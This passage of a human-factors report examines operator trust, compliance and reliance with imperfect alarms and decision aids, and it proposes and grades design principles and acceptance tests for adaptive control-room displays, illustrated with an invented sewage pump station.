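The Dutch survey allows a rough comparison. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year if they flew every month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. If investigators found surprises on far more than 1% of accident flights, this would suggest that surprises and accidents are connected. But the two figures would be counted differently, because pilots reported what they remembered noticing, while investigators search the recorders second by second and already know that something went wrong.

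Flight recorders also run on flights that end safely, so airlines could search those recordings for every uncommanded mode change and measure how long crews took to respond. The search would include changes that did no harm and changes that nobody noticed, but it would not reveal what the pilots expected.

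## Trust and over-reliance: what operators say and what they do

Flight recorders show what pilots did but not what they expected. In a questionnaire, operators can report how much they trust a system without revealing whether they still check it. Researchers who measure both trust and behaviour often find that the two do not match.

None of the experiments described here combined a learned risk model, a changing interface and trained operators. Most tested fixed alarms or advice on students, so they show how people respond to imperfect signals in general.

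### Matching trust to capability

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and the use of automation as a behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and circumstances affect whether the operator does it. For example, a controller may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect use. Trust therefore guides the use of automation without fully determining it. Its influence is greatest when a system is too complex to understand completely, as most learned models are.

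Trust can be too high or too low overall, but it can also have poor resolution, meaning that large differences in a system's ability produce only small differences in trust. At Munich, for example, the go-around model caught 34% of go-arounds at 2 nautical miles from the runway but only 5% at 8 miles. If a controller felt equally safe about an unchanged marker at both distances, their trust would have poor resolution.

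Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how well a person distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. With the go-around model, a controller should trust a red marker much more than an unchanged one, so a single level of trust cannot be right for both.

Trusting automation too much or too little can cause problems. Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 crash in which the pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take over. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefits of using them.

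### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of how people use AI advice. In one, Klingbeil and others deliberately introduced errors, and participants' trust ratings fell more than their use of the advice did. In another, by Fahnenstich and others, higher risk changed participants' stated trust in the AI more than it changed their behaviour.

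One possible explanation is that people change their behaviour only when trust crosses a personal threshold. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built this idea into a model of 16 people in a driving simulator. Participants could switch automated driving on or off, and at some junctions they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload. The researchers did not tell participants that the automation would never fail.

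In the model, trust changes at each time step according to

next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* × difficulty + *c*,

where difficulty is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The values *a*, *b* and *c* differ from person to person. A driver uses the automation when trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

For example, suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is −0.04 and *c* is 0.08. Trust settles at 0.8 on an easy road and falls towards 0.4 in a construction zone. If drivers decide whether to use the automation based only on trust, a driver with a threshold of 0.6 switches it off after seven steps and a driver with a threshold of 0.3 leaves it on, even though both would report the same loss of trust.

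Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most participants' decisions in the real data. Workload mattered for only one person, perhaps because participants had no second task. However, Jeevanandam and Jain tested each person's model on the same drive they had used to fit it, so a good fit is only weak evidence that people decide this way.

Studies of control rooms rarely measure trust well enough to detect such differences. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 recent studies that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explanations. Twelve covered trust, typically through questionnaires or interviews, and some asked a single question about trust in the AI's suggestions. An operator who answers "high" might mean that the alarms are usually right, that they feel reassured when there is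 no alarm, or both.

### False alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance (responding to a signal) and reliance (not checking when there is no signal). *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, reports that his 2004 analysis showed that compliance should depend only on how often signals are correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of a signal is correct. False alarms should therefore make operators respond less readily to signals, and misses should make them check more when there is no signal.

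In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and the others had an aid that gave spoken warnings.

One aid was perfect, and the other two were each right in 48 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false warnings (56% precision, 100% recall). The miss-prone aid gave no false warnings but caught only eight failures (100% precision, 20% recall). Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

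| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time on failures with a correct warning | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Failures reported after a correct warning | Does not apply | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False warnings accepted | Does not apply | None occurred | 35% | None occurred |
| Missed failures that participants caught | Does not apply | None occurred | None occurred | 95% |
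| False reports when the aid was correctly silent | Does not apply | 7% | 8% | 18% |

Two measures of compliance, response rate and response time, gave different results. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid acted on almost as many correct warnings as those with the perfect aid, but took four times as long. Dixon and colleagues infer that these participants checked the gauge before responding. They were also slower than participants with no aid, and worse at distinguishing real failures from normal readings.

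Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its warnings as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch nearly all the failures the aid missed. Misses therefore reduced reliance but not compliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts.

However, false alarms affected both. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the target less well than those with the perfect aid, even before any warning sounded. This suggests they were watching the gauge while the aid was silent, even though this aid never missed a failure.

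Eye tracking supports this interpretation. In an earlier experiment with a simulated drone, described in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked. They report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. If the pilots had relied on the alarm as Meyer's analysis predicts, they could have ignored the gauges until it sounded.

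But participants may have watched the gauge to prepare for a warning, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave one in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that any such preparation did not make responses faster.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that produced both misses and false alarms. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. In some blocks, a red cue predicted that the digit was present and a green cue that it was absent. Participants learned after each image whether they had been right, so misses were as obvious as false alarms.

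The researchers measured how cues changed each person's tendency to report the digit. For images that contained the digit, let *H* be the share that a participant reported correctly. For the other images, let *F* be the share reported wrongly. The participant's decision threshold is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A lower *c* means that the person reports the digit more readily. Compliance is the fall in *c* after a red cue, and reliance is the rise in *c* after a green one, both compared with images that had no cue.

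For example, a participant with an *H* of 70% and an *F* of 30% without cues has a *c* of 0. If these shares rise to 90% and 60% after a red cue, *c* falls to −0.77 and compliance is 0.77. If they instead fall to 50% and 10% after a green cue, *c* rises to 0.64 and reliance is 0.64.

Compliance did not differ significantly between a group whose green cues were correct 75% of the time and one whose green cues were correct 95% of the time. Reliance did depend on the accuracy of the red cues. Participants relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but showed no reliance when only 75% were, even though green cues were correct 90% of the time in both groups.

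Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so check at any sign of unreliability. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while precision had to fall further before compliance suffered. False alarms therefore may not always do more harm than misses.

### When danger is rare

Failures occurred in half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, so an aid that missed most of them was often wrong when it was silent. Real dangers are much rarer. The table uses the go-around and sepsis figures from earlier to show how often each system is correct when it signals and when it is silent.

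| System | Dangers caught | Signals correct | Silences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone aid | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone aid | 20% | 100% | 56% |
| Go-around model at Airport 1 | 43% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Epic's first sepsis model | 33% | 12% | 95% |

With the go-around model, a controller would see a go-around the model had missed in only about one of every 500 unmarked approaches, or about once every five shifts at 100 arrivals a shift. Operators who learn mainly from experience could easily conclude that a situation is safe when there is no warning, because they notice how often this is true but not what share of the dangers the model misses.

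When the threshold is low, most alerts from a system like the sepsis model are false, and the experiments suggest that staff will check before acting, respond slowly or ignore some alerts. Checking may be reasonable, but it reduces the time the model saves them.

If designers raise the threshold to win operators' trust, operators could stop checking unmarked aircraft or patients just when such checks have become more important. A higher threshold makes the model miss more dangers. It also reduces false alarms and so raises precision, which made participants in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues rely more on the absence of an alarm. The SafeOPS team tuned its model toward fewer false alarms.

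### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers usually divide over-reliance into automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice, and complacency, which means failing to notice what the system has missed. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues applied this distinction to the first error after a long run of correct advice, when people have had the least reason to check.

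*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. This is a particular concern in control towers and on hospital wards, where operators nearly always have something else to do. An operator who attends to another task while the system is silent may be using limited attention sensibly, provided that misses are rare enough and do little harm.

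For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers about the warnings and assistance in their own cars. Some who trusted their blind-spot warning had stopped looking over their shoulder before changing lanes. One driver kept assuming that no vehicle was there if no warning appeared, even in a car without the system. Another nearly hit a pole while reversing her son's car because she had forgotten it had no parking sensors.

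Other drivers ignored warnings or switched them off. One turned off lane warnings in the city, where narrow lanes triggered them too often, but left them on for country roads. This is a fairly precise form of trust, because the driver distinguished between conditions in which the system works well and badly. Some drivers changed their behaviour for the better, for example by keeping further from the car in front to avoid triggering the collision warning.

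The same person can rely on a system too much and comply with it too little, which a single trust rating would not show. One driver said that people who get used to a parking alarm can have trouble in cars without one. The same driver had also hit a pole after ignoring the alarm.

Interviews can show that such habits exist but not how common they are. The drivers described what they remembered, and sometimes what their spouses did, with no records from the cars to check these accounts against. Most had owned their current car for less than two years.

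### Persistent distrust

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied people who sorted security alerts with help from a simulated AI tool. Some participants were professional security analysts, and all knew technical systems. The tool gave both good and misleading recommendations.

Some participants accepted more and more recommendations with little checking. Others noticed misleading advice early and kept overriding the tool, even after it had improved. Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experience can make people keep accepting or resisting a system.

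Their experiment cannot establish whether seeing an error early makes people more likely to override the tool later, because all participants saw the same alerts in the same order. Participants may instead have differed in whether they noticed the error, and more sceptical people may be more likely both to notice an error and to override the tool later. To test the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different alert orders.

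Distrust can also reduce performance when a system is good. In the last block of the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, judging by how well the groups with the more accurate cues distinguished the two kinds of image, they could have been right at most about 88% of the time. Following every cue without looking at the images would have made them right about 92% of the time.

If a system's cues are right 92% of the time, operators who cannot tell which ones are wrong should follow all of them, not 92% of them, as long as both kinds of error do equal harm. They should override the system only when they have information that makes an error likely, or when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

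### Graded signals, stated confidence and explanations

A graded signal, sometimes called a likelihood alarm, uses two or more warning levels to show how likely a danger is. In principle, operators can then comply quickly with strong signals without treating weak ones the same way.

Suppose a system gives 100 warnings, of which 54 are correct. If they all look the same, operators learn that barely half are right and may check every one before acting. The designers could instead mark 40 of the warnings as strong, with 36 correct, and the other 60 as weak, with 18 correct. Precision is then 90% for strong warnings and 30% for weak ones. Operators now have a better reason to respond to strong warnings immediately, even though the model has not improved.

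Multiple warning levels work only if they mean different things to the operator. Humm and Abate doubt that controllers could quickly tell what 80% on a display means compared with 85% or 99%. The controllers in their workshops would usually have held a departure whether a go-around was likely or less likely, so a second warning level might not change what they did.

A tool's stated confidence can also persuade people to accept its advice without helping them judge whether the advice is right. In the experiment by Malamas and Koutras, participants were more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations than cautiously worded ones, and some gave the tool's tone as a reason. Frequent high-confidence recommendations led people to accept the tool's advice sooner. A display that shows high confidence too often could therefore increase automation bias, even if it appears more open about uncertainty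 than a plain warning.

Explanations have a similar weakness. Fike and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations changed how much people relied on a model regardless of its performance. Shin found that explanations increased trust when they matched people's ideas of how the system worked. Neither result shows that people became better at rejecting wrong advice, and an explanation that sounds right could make a wrong prediction more convincing.

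Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, used a setting closer to a real control room. Three experienced operators worked with a simulated control panel for an industrial press and an AI system trained on a month of sensor data. One version of the system showed only warnings and error codes, while the other also gave causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports that operators' trust varied less and they were more aware of the situation with the version that gave explanations.

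With only three operators, this result could be due to chance or individual differences. The operators also faced the same four faults with both versions, so they may have recognised some the second time. The extra information included recommended actions, which could have helped operators even if they ignored the explanations. The study used a learned model and trained operators, but the display did not change with the estimated risk.

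*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but does not test, a framework for explanations that adapt to the operator's trust. The system would estimate trust from signals such as brain activity, heart activity and eye movements, then change the length, timing or form of the explanation. For example, an overloaded operator might get a short summary.

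One of its rules allows the system to give reassuring explanations and confidence indicators to restore trust when the AI performs badly. This conflicts with the aim of matching trust to capability, because trust ought to fall if performance really has worsened. A safer rule would compare the estimated trust with the system's recent accuracy and encourage the operator to check more when trust is too high.

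Such a rule needs a good measure of trust, which physiological signals may not provide. A faster heartbeat could mean the operator distrusts the AI, is worried about the danger, or is busy. Fike and colleagues recommend that researchers compare confidence displays, prompts that encourage disagreement, and reminders after errors by their effect on what people do, as well as on how credible the system seems.

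### Trust in the change itself

An operator might trust a prediction without trusting the interface to respond to it well. For example, a nurse may believe that high risk scores are usually right, but dislike it when the patient list reorders itself and she can no longer find the patient she was about to visit.

| | Trust in the prediction | Trust in the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator expects | The marked aircraft will probably go around | The display will change in time, keep important information visible and not change back too soon |
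| What could reduce it | A false signal | An alarm that the display has hidden |
| What a distrustful operator might do | Check the aircraft before acting | Keep a second screen open or switch the adaptation off |

None of the experiments described here measured these separately. Xu and colleagues came closest by having drone pilots rate their awareness separately from their access to safety information, but they did not ask how much the pilots trusted the display to change at the right time.

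Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2020 study in which Reinmüller and others found that drivers with adaptive collision warnings left themselves less time to avoid a collision. In a month-long study of adaptive collision avoidance by Muslim and Itoh, drivers came to understand and respond to the system better. The two systems differed, so the results do not show that longer use removes the risk. Both studies measured behaviour with the whole system, so they also cannot show whether drivers trusted the car's calculation of danger, its way of adapting, or both.

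Researchers could test whether poor display changes reduce operators' trust in the predictions behind them by keeping the predictions the same and varying only how well the display responds. For one group, the display would always change as intended. For the other, it would sometimes hide a useful reading or change back too soon. The researchers would ask about trust in the prediction and in the display separately, and record how often participants checked the underlying data. If the second group trusted the prediction less but checked the data no more often, a badly designed display change could lead operators to ignore good warnings.

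The trial would need to last for months. Tower controllers usually learn within minutes whether a go-around prediction was correct, but they may use a display for months before it hides something they need. Until then, they have little evidence about whether to trust it. By comparison, the 80 main trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment took 40 minutes, and participants in the studies by Jeevanandam and Jain and by Malamas and Koutras each attended one session.

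## Design principles for keeping operators in control, and the evidence for each

Designers have to decide what an adaptive display is allowed to do before anyone relies on it. Researchers and regulators have written principles for this, based mostly on interviews, experience with older control rooms and experiments on related systems.

### Where the principles come from

In *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis supported by the control-system maker ABB, Öberg (2026) asks how generative AI could adapt the screens of oil and gas operators. Öberg interviewed eight people and calls them all operators in the abstract, but only two had operator roles, both in pulp and paper. The others designed interfaces, managed projects or performance, or worked on AI.

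From the interviews and earlier research, Öberg derived six principles:

- Keep the layout stable.
- Use colour and other emphasis sparingly to guide attention.
- Add context to alarms, such as likely causes and past solutions.
- Gather information from scattered sources and earlier shifts.
- Adapt less when time is short or the system is uncertain.
- Let operators understand and override changes.

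Six interface designers tried three of these principles in a one-hour online workshop. They had ten minutes to read the principles and sketch an interface for a process that separates oil from water. Four worked from the alarm principle, and two combined all three. They found the principles clear but drew six quite different interfaces, so a clear principle still leaves most of the design to the designer. No operator tried any of the designs, and Öberg's own examples are static images. Öberg calls the workshop a first indication of relevance rather than a validation.

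The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives more detailed guidance in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which its staff use to review control rooms in nuclear power plants. The 2020 revision includes five guidelines on adaptive automation, and *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) examines them one by one. Under these guidelines, designers should define the roles of people and machine in advance and give operators controls for changing the automation. If the automation can change by itself, operators should learn what triggered the change, get notice in time to override it, and see confirmation afterwards.

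These guidelines concern shifts of work between people and machines, so applying them to a display that only changes its appearance goes beyond their original purpose. Higgins and colleagues found that the guidance covers monitoring and failure detection adequately but gives reviewers too little on which triggers to use, where to set thresholds, and how long each arrangement should last. It also includes advice to leave time for an override but doesn't specify the control operators would use.

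Neither set of principles is legally binding. The NRC describes each of its criteria as "not a requirement", and its reviewers can accept a design that departs from one. Companies that build and run US nuclear plants must still comply with laws, NRC regulations and their licences. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of those regulations requires "state-of-the-art" human factors programmes, and that the guidelines help NRC staff judge whether a plant has one.

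Humm and Abate noted in 2022 that ground-based air traffic control tools did not need the formal certification that aircraft electronics do, because the tools were still decision aids with very limited automation. They put the go-around tool at Level 1, "assistance to human", in the European aviation regulator's classification of AI.

### An invented pump station

Sewage flows into an underground tank, and three pumps lift it to a treatment works. If the level in the tank reaches 5 metres, sewage spills into a river. The operator's screen has a diagram of the tank and pumps in the middle, an alarm list at the bottom, and a strip of readings along the top. A panel on the right is normally empty.

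A learned model estimates the chance of a spill within the next two hours, and the interface changes when the estimate passes 20%. One rainy evening, rags begin to clog pump 2. The pump still runs but moves less water, and the level rises.

### Layout, emphasis and vital information

With a stable layout, a graph of pump 2's flow fills the right-hand panel and nothing else on the screen moves. The NRC recommends a standard screen organisation, with areas reserved for information such as alarms and messages. One of the operators Öberg interviewed had learned where everything was on the screen and expected a changing layout to slow the search for faults. The other compared a changing layout to somebody moving the folders on a computer desktop.

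The drawback is that the panel stays empty most of the time, while everything else has to be smaller. The evidence for this principle is indirect. Gajos and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with predictable interfaces, but their participants were using ordinary software. In Hallenberg and Palmgren's early test, military operators lost track when several windows changed at once, which also suggests that designers should limit changes to one place at a time.

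To emphasise pump 2, the display turns its symbol from grey to orange and leaves pumps 1 and 3 unchanged. The healthy pumps stay fully visible because the operator needs to know whether they can take over pump 2's work, although fading them would make pump 2 stand out more. An interface designer told Öberg that control screens should be mostly grey so that abnormal colours are hard to miss. This also limits how much a display can emphasise, because if a storm affected every pump and turned them all orange, the colour would no longer show the operator where to look.

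Öberg's principle on emphasis also allows the interface to filter information, which could mean hiding it. Participants in Hallenberg and Palmgren's experiment struggled to spot targets that a filter had faded, which is a reason for caution. That filter did not switch on by itself, though, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about interfaces that adapt automatically.

A prediction should also look different from an alarm. An operator who mistakes a predicted spill for a measured one might open an emergency outlet unnecessarily. Humm and Abate recount how pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps, because the two switches were identical and side by side. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear switch and a wedge to the flap switch, and the errors almost disappeared. At the pump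 station, orange could always mean a prediction and red a measured alarm, with different symbols for operators who cannot tell the colours apart.

The strip along the top never changes. Designers can choose what goes in it by asking what an operator would need to take over by hand. In a design workshop run by Xu and colleagues, a professional pilot said that when a drone loses satellite positioning, the pilot must know which way it is facing to know which command to give. At the pump station, the operator would need to know the tank level, the flow in and out, and which pumps are running.

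The strip works only if it stays short. Öberg's interviewees said that companies add things to control screens and rarely remove them. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this principle directly. They compared their fixed and adaptive displays and found no significant difference in pilots' access to safety information.

### Notice, reasons and the right to refuse

When the panel opens, its heading reads "Spill risk 24%. Pump 2 running, flow down 30%." The heading stays until the operator acknowledges it. A small notice could appear earlier, at 15%, to warn that the panel may soon open. But each notice gives the operator more to read, and an estimate that hovers around 15% would trigger notices repeatedly unless the designers set separate levels for turning the notice on and off.

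Studies of automation surprise suggest that a brief label is not enough to tell operators what the system is doing. Pilots have overlooked short mode labels, and some participants in the Norwegian vessel experiment could not tell whether the vessel was acting or only making a suggestion. But neither study compared the same change with and without an announcement.

The reason in the heading should be something the operator can check, such as pump 2's flow, because explanations can make people rely on a system more without making them better at spotting its errors. NRC guidelines quoted by Higgins and colleagues recommend letting operators request the basis for the automation's advice and adjust the level of detail. The heading can therefore be short, with more detail available on request.

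One designer in Öberg's workshop asked how operators could be sure that an AI-generated action plan was correct. Öberg proposes that the AI should draw on approved procedures and past incident reports, so that the operator can trace each suggestion to its source. This would let the operator catch an invented procedure, but not a real procedure applied to the wrong fault, such as instructions for unclogging pump 2 when the problem is a stuck valve.

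Operators also need a way to reject changes. "Undo" would empty the panel again, and "freeze" would hold the screen still for ten minutes while the operator works on the pump. New alarms would still appear in the list during a freeze. An operator who forgets the freeze could read old values as current, so the frozen panel has to show how old its values are, and the freeze has to end automatically.

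Researchers have tested approval before a change, but not undo or freeze. In Lavie and Meyer's driving experiments, the versions in which the driver chose or approved changes had mixed results. Watkins and colleagues studied people working through emergency procedures in a nuclear plant simulator, where the automation either waited for their consent or went ahead unless they stopped it. Going ahead without consent sometimes produced faster responses, but in some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, especially on simpler tasks. Asking for consent may therefore take less effort than designers expect, although Watkins and colleagues varied who carried out the steps of a procedure, not what the screen showed.

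Öberg places the six principles mainly at the two lowest of Lavie and Meyer's four levels, where the interface either does not adapt or only suggests changes. Yet in the thesis's own examples, colours change and a warning triangle appears without anyone choosing them, which is full adaptation by Lavie and Meyer's definitions. The principles are easier to apply if designers acknowledge this and decide, for each kind of change, whether it needs the operator's agreement.

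### Fallback, training and records

Suppose pump 2's flow meter fails at 20:31. The model has lost an important input, so the interface stops adapting and displays "Prediction off since 20:31: no signal from pump 2 flow meter." The diagram, top strip and alarm list work as before, and a separate float switch still sounds an alarm when the tank is nearly full. If the panel was already open, it keeps its last contents, greyed out and marked with the time, because an operator could take a cleared panel as good news, much as the pilots of Air France 447 could have taken the silence of the stall warning.

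The interface should also switch to the fixed display when conditions are unlike anything in the model's training data. One operator told Öberg that an AI monitoring system at work was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged a lot, so that somebody had to step in. Switching removes help at what may be the hardest moment, so operators need enough practice with the fixed display to manage without the adaptive one. NRC guidelines cover marking invalid data and having backup systems available, but none of the experiments described so far tested a fallback from an adaptive display to a fixed one. The drone pilots often forgot to switch back to their normal view, which suggests only that the return should not depend on the operator's memory.

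Higgins and colleagues report that training, which Öberg's principles do not cover, emerged as a very significant factor when the NRC developed its automation guidelines. At the pump station, operators could practise on recorded data in which the model sometimes raises a false alarm, misses a clog or loses a sensor. If the model fails in half of the exercises but in only one real case out of fifty, operators may learn to distrust it too much, so instructors should also tell them how often it fails in service.

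The evidence is mixed on whether it helps operators to know how a system adapts or fails. Participants in Dixon and colleagues' experiment knew which errors their aid would make and mostly adjusted sensibly. But drivers in Reinmüller's studies became less safe when they knew how their warnings adapted, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew lost control despite the instructions Boeing had issued. Practising the response to a failure is different from having the failure explained, and none of these cases tested practice with an adaptive interface.

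Finally, the system logs every change. Each entry needs the estimate, the threshold, the input values, the model version, what was on the screen and what the operator did. If the operator starts a spare pump and the spill never happens, a correct prediction would look false without a record of the operator's action. The record of the screen lets investigators check whether pump 2's flow was visible.

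The log can also help the next shift. Öberg's interviewees said that a process may take hours or several shifts to respond to a new setting, and that the incoming operator can miss this in the handover notes. If the operator saw in the log that a colleague had undone the same change twice, they would know that either the model is currently wrong or the colleague has dismissed a real problem. Storage costs little, but operators may stop using "undo" if managers use the log to judge them.

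### Grading the evidence

In the table, "tested directly" means an experiment varied the feature in an interface that could change by itself. None of those experiments included a learned model of outside danger or a full group of trained operators.

| Principle | Grade | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the layout stable | Inferred from related studies | Predictability in ordinary software; operators confused by several windows changing |
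| Emphasise rather than hide | Inferred from related studies | Faded targets were harder to find |
| Announce the change and its reason | Inferred from related studies | Surprised pilots; participants unsure what a vessel was doing |
| Let the operator refuse a change | Tested directly, mixed results | Driving experiments with four levels of adaptivity |
| Let the operator undo or freeze it | Expert judgement | NRC guidance on overrides; Öberg's interviews |
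| Keep vital information visible | Tested directly, no clear result | Fixed and adaptive displays for drone pilots |
| Fall back to a fixed display | Expert judgement | NRC guidance on degraded systems; accident reports |
| Train with failures | Inferred from related studies, mixed results | Experiments with known errors; drivers who knew about adaptation |
| Log changes | Expert judgement | The difficulty of judging predictions that people act on |

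A principle with a low grade may still be right. Logging needs little experimental support because it hardly affects what the operator sees. Fallback has the same grade but needs testing much more urgently, because a badly timed switch could cause an accident.

### Where the principles conflict

Öberg advises adapting the interface less when time is short. An AI specialist in the interviews warned that adaptation could put operators in a "danger zone" when they have to react quickly, because they must keep track of the interface while the process moves on. However, this advice seems to rule out the main use of a risk-driven interface, which would have little value if it changed only in calm periods.

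A forecast can resolve this if it comes early enough. The panel opens while there is still plenty of time, and the screen layout then stays the same. Once the tank is within ten minutes of spilling, only the alarms and readings change.

Asking for consent and giving reasons must both fit into the same available time. Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice a message, 12 seconds to read a 40-word explanation and 15 seconds to decide whether to accept a change, for a total of 47 seconds. The tank is at 3.8 metres, so it has 1.2 metres left.

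| Fault | Rise in level | Time until spill | Share taken by notice, explanation and consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 2 slowly clogs | 2 cm per minute | 60 minutes | 1.3% |
| All pumps lose power in a storm | 40 cm per minute | 3 minutes | 26% |

With a clogged pump, the operator has plenty of time for a full explanation. In the power failure, the same explanation uses up a quarter of the available time before anyone has tried to restart a pump. Designers could shorten the explanation to one reading, but the operator would still have to make a decision about the screen when they should be deciding about the pumps.

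A workable rule is for the interface to ask for consent only when a change takes something away from the operator, such as a reading, a familiar position or a task. Coloring pump 2 orange takes nothing away, so the interface can do it immediately and provide an undo button. Hiding the healthy pumps would need consent, and the interface should not propose it during an emergency.

Generative AI creates another conflict because its appeal is that it can compose a screen for a situation nobody planned for, whereas the NRC recommends roles that designers define in advance. Higgins and colleagues accept that fixed options limit workload and make training possible, but suggest that the guidance should also acknowledge the benefits of letting operators tailor the automation to the situation. Öberg proposes constraining the generated content with fixed rules. At the pump station, the rules would set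 the panel's position, size and colours, while the AI chose which graph to show and wrote the heading. This gives up most of the freedom that distinguishes generated interfaces from older ones. The wording could still vary between two identical faults, which would make it harder for operators to recognise the second one.

### An acceptance test

A company could follow all these principles and still end up with operators who are slower to notice what the model misses. Before relying on the adaptive display, the company should compare it with a fixed one in a simulator. The fixed display should show the same risk estimate, as a small number that is always in the same place. Otherwise any benefit might come from the prediction rather than from the change in the display.

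Each display then faces three situations, which gives six groups of operators.

| Prediction | What happens | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pump 2 clogs and the estimate rises | The tank spills |
| False | A faulty meter raises the estimate, but the pumps are fine | The operator opens the emergency outlet or stops a healthy pump |
| Missed | Pump 2 clogs and the estimate stays low | The operator notices only when the float alarm sounds |

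When the model misses the clog, the adaptive display does not change, so the two screens look almost the same. Any difference in how soon operators notice the clog must come from habits they formed earlier. Operators therefore need several practice shifts with their display before the test, and the model should usually be right during those shifts.

The test should begin with a long quiet period, for example two hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching suggests that a 20-minute session would make both displays look better than they are. Each operator should face only one event, because after the first they will be waiting for another.

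The researchers time detection from the first abnormal reading to the operator's first check of pump 2, and recovery from that check until the level is back to normal. To measure awareness, they stop the simulation and ask which pump has lost flow, whether the tank will spill and how soon. Because these questions can reveal the fault, a random share of operators should answer them partway through the event and end their session at that point, while the others continue without interruption.

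The NRC's own programme for validating control rooms has some of the same features. As Higgins and colleagues describe it, companies must consider automation failures and tasks in which people monitor important automatic systems. The companies also record operators' omissions, wrong actions and extra work, such as searching through screens. Higgins and colleagues point out that an operator's main tasks change whenever adaptive automation changes its role, so one list of correct actions cannot cover the whole test. The pump-station researchers would need separate lists for the normal display, the open panel and the fallback.

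### How many trials without a failure

Suppose that every operator in one group succeeds. If each has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a failure rate of 5% and 60 trials, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A display that failed 5% of the time would therefore rarely get through 60 trials without a failure. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is

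1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%. To allow one failure and still stay below 5%, a company needs 93 trials and has to choose that number before it starts. If it planned 60 and added 33 more only after seeing a failure, it would give the display a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for.

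Independence is harder to achieve than the number 60 suggests. Six operators who each complete ten trials do not provide 60 independent results, because someone who never checks the pumps may fail every time. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 60 trials are then worth about 16 independent ones, and the limit rises from 5% to about 17%.

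With one event per operator, 60 trials in each of the six groups would take 360 operators, far more than most companies employ. Several companies could share a test, or they could start with only the false and missed predictions on the adaptive display, which would take 120 operators. But without testing the fixed display too, they could not tell whether the adaptive one was better or worse. Even with both displays, 60 operators per group would be too few to tell unless the difference was large. Researchers need roughly 140 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 15% one.

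Whether a 5% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises and what backup the operator has. If the model misses ten clogs a year, a 5% failure rate means an operator relies on the float alarm about once every two years. A water company might accept that if the alarm leaves enough time to start a spare pump. If the alarm sounds only three minutes before a spill, the company should lower the float switch before discussing the display.
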